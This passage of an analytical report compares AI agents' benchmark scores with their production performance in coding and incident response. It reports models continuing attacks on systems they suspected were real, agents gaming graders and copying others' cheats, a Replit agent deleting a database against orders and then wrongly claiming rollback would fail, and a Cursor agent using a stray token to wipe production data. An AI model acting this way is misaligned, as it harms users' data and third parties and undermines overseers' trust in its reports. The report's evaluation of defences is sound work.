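The models had evidence that the systems were real, but discounted it and carried on with the task. According to Open Magazine's *Claude Found the Internet*, one older model continued its attack after it began to suspect that the target was real. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to how it wants its models to act, and found no attempt to conceal it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes these incidents and the one at UK AISI to motivated reasoning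 and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

The models can fairly be defended on the grounds that the instructions were false and an agent has to be able to rely on what it is told. This excuses their first steps better than it excuses continuing after signs of a real system had appeared. It also doesn't fit the UK AISI case, where the testers had deliberately switched on internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the test and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs.

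Neither case shows how often this would happen in operations work. The models were attacking systems, as instructed, and ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic searched about 481 million records and found no further incidents as serious as the four, but such an incident was probably impossible in most of them. The same belief could still cause harm in operations, where an agent that mistakes production for a test may delete a database to see what happens. A benchmark that tells agents they are in a sandbox cannot measure whether they would notice if they weren't.

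### How well the defences work

The best-supported defence is a grader that agents cannot see or reach. In SWE-Marathon, agents can see some tests, but stricter hidden tests decide the result. Other programs block forbidden network access and look for signs of tampering. All 132 known exploits failed. If they were independent attempts, a success rate of up to 2.2% would still be consistent with that result. Desai and colleagues point out that their review cannot detect an agent fitting its code to the visible tests.

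Benchmark developers can find many exploitable flaws before release by having agents attack their tasks. Desai and colleagues cite a study of five major benchmarks for command-line agents in which over 15% of tasks had graders that an agent could game. Like Fu and colleagues, they run a cheating agent against each candidate task and fix the flaws it finds. A stronger model may find flaws that the first agent missed, so developers need to repeat the attack when one becomes available.

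New faults protect against memorised answers, but there is little direct evidence of how much. Agents score lower on SREGym's new kinds of failure, though this may only be because those failures are harder. Clark and colleagues can generate thousands of combinations of fault and target, but these protect less than their number suggests, because an agent that has learned to look for a wrong port will find it in any service.

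When agents share their work, catching one agent's cheat may not stop others from cheating. In Vaid's experiments, 34% of agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had rejected, about the same share as when the record was empty. A team of agents would need to both reject cheats and keep them out of the shared record.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, and OpenAI now recommends privately written tasks, but outsiders cannot inspect private tasks for errors. Wang, Pradel and Liu could find wrong patches among those that passed SWE-bench Verified because the tasks and tests were public. With a private benchmark, readers have to trust its owner to look for such errors and report them.

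## Agents at work in production compared with their test scores

Even when a test is sound and an agent passes it without cheating, the agent may do worse or better at work than its score suggests. Evidence about agents at work comes from code reviews, companies that run on-call agents, surveys, delivery records and incident reports. Much of it comes from companies that sell agents, and very little of it includes a fair comparison.

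### Would a maintainer accept the patch?

A project may not want a patch even if it passes every test. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI-written patches for tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed and were included to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

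They also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had really merged (added to their code) in the past, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divides each model's merge rate by 0.68. If $g$ is the average share of tasks on which the agents passed the tests, and $m$ the share on which maintainers would merge the patch, METR's two results in percentage points are

$$g - m = 34.9 \qquad \text{and} \qquad g - \frac{m}{0.68} = 24.2.$$

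On average, agents passed the tests on an estimated 58% of tasks but produced a mergeable patch on only about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass, but the adjusted averages give a rejection rate closer to 42%.

The adjustment is uncertain. With 47 human patches, the true acceptance rate could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%, which alone would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The adjustment also assumes that maintainers wrongly reject AI patches as often as human ones. But the basic result does not depend on the adjustment, since the unadjusted gap is larger.

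Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In others, the patch broke other code or did not fix the issue. METR does not conclude that agents cannot write acceptable patches, because the agents had one attempt and no feedback, while a human contributor would revise the patch after review. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainer's judgement into a benchmark. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue that correct code is no longer enough and that a benchmark should test whether the maintainer would merge it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers decide the grade. The criteria cover the program's behaviour, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions.

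Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes the version of the benchmark released in October. More than 20 maintainers each spent over 40 hours per task. A patch scores zero if it misses any blocking criterion. Otherwise, its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. The score is therefore not a merge rate. An agent that meets all the blocking criteria on 60% of tasks, and earns 75% of the available credit on those tasks, scores 45%.

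Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, the highest of the eight models in Cognition's comparison, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%. Both had scored above 53% on version 1.1. SWE-2 fell from 50.0% to 23.9%, and from third place to sixth. The average reference solution for the new tasks covers 67% more files and has 89% more lines.

FrontierCode's requests also leave more requirements unstated. If a request describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a similar part, the agent is supposed to fix both. The unstated requirement in DevOps-Gym's task with the unnamed build tags seemed unfair. Cognition's rule for FrontierCode is that a careful reader must be able to infer any unstated requirement from the request and the code, and the tasks are fair only if they follow it.

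The benchmark may be stricter than the reviews it is meant to reproduce. In 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project accepted, and Cognition's checks often found cases that the accepted changes had missed. The maintainers in METR's study were similarly strict and rejected about a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

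In June 2026, a US export control directive cut off all customers' access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. Most of its users moved to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the interruption to test whether the higher score made a difference in real work.

Hua followed 297 Fable 5 users on GitHub and compared them with 8,908 developers who used Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. The outcome was the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that were merged within seven days. In simplified form, with $F$ for the Fable 5 users' merge rate and $C$ for the comparison group's, the effect of access is

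$$(F_{\text{with}} - F_{\text{without}}) - (C_{\text{with}} - C_{\text{without}}).$$

"With" means the days when Fable 5 was available, and "without" means the days when it was not. If a holiday changes both groups' merge rates equally, the subtraction removes its effect.

Access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by an estimated 1.4 percentage points (95% interval -1.4 to +4.3). Hua also examined five upgrades from one Claude model to the next. Among developers who switched, the share of work merged was 0.9 points lower afterwards (-1.9 to +0.2).

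But before Fable 5 came out, its future users already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so the merge rate could rise by at most 7.3 points, less than the 11-point lead on the benchmark. A merge is also weaker evidence here than in METR's study, because in a sample of 2,019 pull requests, authors had merged 95% themselves, and 90% had no approval from anyone else. When Fable 5 returned, its former users named it in only 27% of their pull requests.

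Hua checked outcomes that had more room to improve. Developers merged about three quarters of their pull requests within an hour, and the estimated change in that share with access to Fable 5 was 0.0 percentage points (interval -5.8 to +5.8). After upgrades, developers who switched merged an estimated 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who did not (interval -4.9% to +10.2%). The paper's title is therefore too strong, because the results are compatible with 10% more finished work a week, which a company would gladly pay for, and they do not measure the time that developers saved.

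Hua's main explanation is that developers mostly give agents work that the older model could already do. The pull requests support this, since neither the length of their descriptions nor the share of new features changed after the upgrades. If this is right, a better model helps little until developers give it harder work.

Some mistakes are found only after a change is merged. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that corrected a merged one. Among 4,505 merged agent changes from 2024 and 2025, 4.5% were corrected within 30 days. Over a shared period, the rates were 3.7% for agents' changes and 2.3% for people's. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's (1.10 to 2.39). The agent that made the original change also wrote about 70% of the fixes to agents' changes.

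In the introduction to their paper on SREGym, Clark and colleagues cite a much more alarming figure, from a report that 43% of AI-made code changes escape testing and cause production issues. Both figures could be correct, because a production issue may never lead to a pull request that refers back to the change that caused it. Still, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked individual changes against a human baseline, so their figure is the better guide, at least for popular open-source projects.

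### On-call agents, as their makers describe them

*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning about responses from an AI model stalling halfway. An agent picked up the ticket and posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The account is also an advertisement, since Somarouthu works on Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, and his team uses the product it sells to investigate failures in Kiro's own service.

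The agent has many more resources than agents in most tests. It can use 107 playbooks, each written for one kind of situation, and search hundreds of past investigations. It has read-only access to the company's cloud accounts. When the evidence is ambiguous, it queries models from three providers and investigates further if their answers differ. Engineers' corrections carry over into later sessions.

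According to Somarouthu, 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. At that rate, an investigation with 32 calls contains, on average, one that does something else, which may be as harmless as posting to a ticket. The figure doesn't measure how often the agent's diagnosis is right.

In the Sunday case, the agent narrowed the cause of the stalls to either a software bug or a capacity change and left the decision to the engineer. This saved someone on call an investigation in the middle of the night, but a similar answer would probably lose marks on SREGym, where the grading requires a specific mechanism.

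Anthropic's engineers also use Claude during incidents. In the conference talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026) describes Claude as superhuman at reading logs and traces but weak at telling a cause from a coincidence, and argues that it cannot replace human judgement. Anthropic has no commercial reason to exaggerate that weakness. Clark and colleagues saw the same weakness on SREGym, where agents often blamed the first plausible anomaly.

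Few accounts of on-call agents give an accuracy figure. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says customers report up to 94% accuracy in finding root causes with its DevOps Agent. In a conference session summarised in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, AWS staff reported an 86% success rate on more than 1,000 internal incidents. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tests OpsHarness on one company's production anomalies. OpsHarness adds learned company knowledge to general coding agents. For *ARGUS* (2026), Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner built a read-only assistant that posts diagnoses in Slack.

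| Agent | What it investigated | Correct cause | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS DevOps Agent | Incidents at preview customers | Up to 94% | The seller, from customers' reports |
| AWS DevOps Agent | Over 1,000 incidents inside Amazon | 86% | The seller |
| OpsHarness | Production anomalies at one company | 74% on the first answer | Its developers |
| The same coding agents without OpsHarness | The same anomalies | 24% on the first answer | The developers of OpsHarness |
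| ARGUS | Ten injected faults | 10 of 10 | Its developers |

None of these figures comes from an independent party. The ARGUS result is also based on only ten successes in a row, which are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. AWS reports that 86% of tickets in Amazon's advertising business received an automated analysis, but this figure measures coverage, unlike the 86% from Amazon cited above. Investigation time in the advertising business fell by 58% and the time to resolve an incident by 33%, but there was no comparison group, so the agent may not have caused all of the improvement.

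*AWS just shipped an AI on-call engineer. We tested it*, a hands-on test by AWS Fundamentals, is less favorable. It praises the evidence that the DevOps Agent collects but warns that the agent can confidently name the wrong cause, so users shouldn't apply its fixes blindly. The six on-call engineers whom Senja and colleagues interviewed also doubted the fixes that ARGUS recommended, though they trusted its diagnoses.

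### Why surveys and delivery records prove little

DORA, a research programme at Google, surveys thousands of software professionals about how their teams work. In its 2024 survey, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with slightly lower throughput and an estimated 7.2% drop in delivery stability, which reflects how often releases cause failures or need unplanned fixes. In the 2025 survey, teams that used more AI reported higher throughput but still less stable delivery. Google sells AI coding tools, so the finding on stability runs against its interest.

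These are correlations, and different kinds of teams adopt AI at different rates. Suppose that AI has no effect on failures at all. At young companies, 10% of releases fail and 80% of teams use AI heavily, while at banks 4% fail and 20% of teams do. If there are equally many teams of each kind, the failure rates are

$$\text{heavy users: } 0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 4\% = 8.8\%$$

$$\text{other teams: } 0.2 \times 10\% + 0.8 \times 4\% = 5.2\%$$

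Heavy users of AI can look much worse than other users even if AI changed nothing. Statistical controls can correct for other differences between the groups only if the survey measured them. Failures might also lead to AI use, since a team with many failures has a reason to try new tools.

Comparing only the total merge rates of real pull requests can also rank models in the wrong order or suggest a difference that doesn't exist. When Hua pooled all pull requests that named either model over seven days in July and August, the merge rate was 2.6 percentage points higher for those naming Opus 4.8, the weaker model. Within the same developer and project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer statistically significant.

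Comparing a team before and after it adopts agents is also not enough to show what effect the agents had. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers and found that their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive after agents arrived, but reviews changed in the same way in projects without agents.

That finding also makes rising merge rates harder to interpret. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) reports that developers merged a larger share of pull requests by Claude, Copilot and Devin in the fourth quarter than in the first, and suggests that people and agents had adapted to one another. If reviewers had become more lenient, merge rates would have risen even without better code.

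Surveys are also unreliable because people misjudge their own speed. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers believed that AI tools had made them 20% faster when the tools had made them 19% slower. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), John Allspaw, who studies how engineers handle incidents, brings up that trial when a reader mentions how much time AI saves on incident reviews. He also asks which data the AI leaves out as unimportant when it builds a timeline, since a faster review may be less complete.

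The measured slowdown is probably out of date, and repeating the trial has proved difficult. Becker, Rush and colleagues started a larger trial in August 2025 but no longer trust its results, as they explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. These developers are likely to gain the most from AI, so the trial would underestimate its benefit without them.

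### Two deleted databases and a dispute at Amazon

In July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit deleted the production database of an app that the investor Jason Lemkin was building, although he had told it to change nothing. The agent then told him that a rollback could not restore the data, but the rollback worked. Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the platform would separate development databases from production ones.

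The second deletion happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to its founder, Jer Crane, an agent in the code editor Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, encountered a login problem while working in a test environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway. The volume held the production data and its backups. Railway later recovered the data.

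Nobody seriously disputes that either deletion happened, but people disagree about who was responsible for the one at PocketOS. The agent went far beyond its task, as agents often did in UnderSpecBench, but it could do so only because the token had such broad permissions and Railway's interface carried out the deletion without requiring confirmation. A benchmark that tests only the agent would miss the part of the failure that better permissions could have prevented.

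Amazon disputes press accounts of how far AI tools contributed to its outages. In February 2026, the press reported that Kiro had deleted and rebuilt an environment two months earlier, taking down a cost-reporting service. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions. In March, after failures of Amazon's shopping site, reporters quoted an internal briefing that linked a series of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents had involved an AI tool and that AI-written code had caused none of them. It still tightened its rules for changing important systems.

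Amazon had outages and responded with stricter controls, but how much AI contributed to the outages is not established. Clark and colleagues write that AI-generated code already causes outages at major services. Amazon's case supports that claim only if the company's denial is false.

Such cases prove that a failure is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody knows how many agents had similar access and did no harm. Ten known deletions would mean a rate of one in 1,000 if agents had worked on production databases 10,000 times, but one in a million if they had done so ten million times. The count of deletions is also unreliable, because although Lemkin and Crane wrote publicly about theirs, a company that restores its data from a backup may never mention the deletion.

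### Reasons a score may be too high or too low

Most live tests plant a fault that has a known repair and give the agent a fresh system where mistakes do no harm. On SREGym, agents recovered from wrong diagnoses partly because they could keep trying repairs. On a production database, each failed attempt could lose data or prolong the outage. A real alert may also be a false alarm, unlike a planted fault. These differences would make test scores overstate how well agents repair production systems unattended.

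There is good evidence that tests can make agents look worse at diagnosis than they are. OpsHarness, which stores what it has learned about a company's systems and past incidents, roughly tripled the accuracy of general coding agents. Accuracy rose in all six combinations of harness and model. With the open-weight model GLM-5.2 in an open-source harness, it rose from 23% to 73%.

The evidence comes from one company, and stored knowledge will help most when a new incident resembles an old one. But a gain of 50 points is larger than most differences between models on the benchmarks described earlier. Other deployed agents also get help from stored knowledge. ARGUS, for example, found a matching runbook (a written procedure for a known type of alert) for nine of its ten faults.

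Human colleagues also help agents in production. In one incident, OpsHarness listed three possible causes, and an engineer found that only the third, a database synchronisation fault, was right. A test that grades only the first answer would count this as a failure. It was a partial success, because the list included the right cause but the engineer also had to check two wrong ones.

Agents also lose credit on coding tasks when tests are overly specific, like those OpenAI found in its audits. Scores go out of date quickly. Fu and colleagues tested models from the autumn of 2026, but the published results for most other operations benchmarks cover only older models.

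Test scores can understate or overstate how well an agent will do in production, depending on how it is used. A company that wants help with diagnosis, and will supply its runbooks and an engineer to check the answers, can probably expect better results than the test scores. If it plans to let an agent repair production systems alone, it should expect worse, because the agent's actions would have consequences that hardly any test includes.

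### Whether the agent should be able to act

Beth Adele Long, who works with Allspaw at the consultancy Adaptive Capacity Labs, recommends limiting AI tools to read-only access during incidents. Salter reports that Long first considered an exception for trivial cases but dropped it, reasoning that any access powerful enough to be useful is also likely to be dangerous. Long thinks incidents are confusing enough without "a bizarre decision that was implemented at AI speed".

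Long's other point is that engineers know which colleagues are usually right and can weigh a short remark accordingly, while an AI tool tends to produce long, confident text that takes more effort to check. Allspaw agrees that responders evaluate what their colleagues tell them, but adds that they draw on their experience with the person and on how that person reached the conclusion. Both advise companies on incidents, and Salter's employer, Uptime Labs, sells training for human responders, so they too have an interest.

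Long also argues that a bad prediction harms responders much more than a good one helps them. A simple calculation shows how accurate an agent then has to be. Let $a$ be the share of correct diagnoses, $s$ the time that a correct one saves and $c$ the time that a wrong one costs. The agent saves time on average if

$$a\,s > (1-a)\,c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \frac{c}{s} < \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

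With AWS's figure of 86%, a wrong diagnosis can waste up to 6.1 times as much time as a correct one saves before the agent loses time overall. At 74%, the limit is 2.8 times, and at 24% it is 0.3. Read-only access keeps $c$ low, because the worst result of a wrong diagnosis is a misled engineer. If the agent can act, $c$ may include a deleted database, so even 99% accuracy could be too low.

Companies that let agents act reply that people can no longer keep up. Stevens (2026), in *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*, reports an interview with Venkat Ramakrishnan, president of NeuBird AI, whose product uses an agent to coordinate incident response. He says some customers were receiving millions of alerts a day when they signed up, while their operations teams stayed the same size or shrank. He adds that critical vulnerabilities now appear almost daily, and that one large technology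 company used to need a week to install a patch.

Delay causes harm, and a rule that forbids all action doesn't account for that. But Ramakrishnan's claim that the agent can build and install a patch in "milliseconds to seconds" is hard to believe, because building and testing software usually takes minutes. NeuBird sells the agent, and the broadcaster that interviewed Ramakrishnan was a paid media partner of the conference.

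In practice, the two sides are closer than they sound, and they disagree mainly about actions that nobody approves individually. NeuBird's agent works within the customer's policies, approvals and gates. At Property Finder, an AWS customer, the agent takes 14 minutes from the alert to a pull request proposing a repair, which someone can still review before it takes effect. AWS reports that its advertising business has begun to experiment with agents that ship fixes autonomously, but it has published no error rate for them.

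A sensible limit on what agents may do alone would depend on the action. Restarting one copy of a service is easy to reverse and often useful, so an agent with a good record might do it alone. In most incidents, deleting data is neither urgent nor reversible. The deletions at Replit and PocketOS strongly support withholding permission to delete data, but they are only weak evidence against letting agents restart a service.

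### Does a higher rank predict better results at work?

No published study appears to have measured whether agents that rank higher on an operations benchmark also resolve more production incidents. The closest study for coding is Hua's. In six upgrades where both models had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the newer model scored 5 to 18 points higher. The merge rate fell slightly in five of the six, and none of the changes was statistically significant. However, all the models came from one company, and merge rates that were already high would have hidden much of any relationship with benchmark scores.

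The usual measure would be Spearman's rank correlation. With $n$ agents and a difference $d_i$ between agent $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

A rank correlation ($\rho$) of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relationship. For the eight models that Cognition ran on both versions of FrontierCode, $\rho = 0.83$. A comparison with production work would probably give a lower figure, because these are two versions of the same test by the same company. Eight agents are also too few for a precise estimate, since the 95% interval would run from roughly 0.3 to 0.97.

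The main obstacle to comparing agents in production is that most companies run only one, and each incident happens only once. A company could instead give several agents read-only access and let them investigate the same live incidents in parallel, hide their answers from the engineer on call, and later compare each diagnosis with the cause the engineers established. The Kiro team already puts some questions to models from three providers at once, so this would need little new engineering. The trial would test only diagnosis. Repairs are harder to compare because the first one that works ends the incident before the other agents can try theirs.
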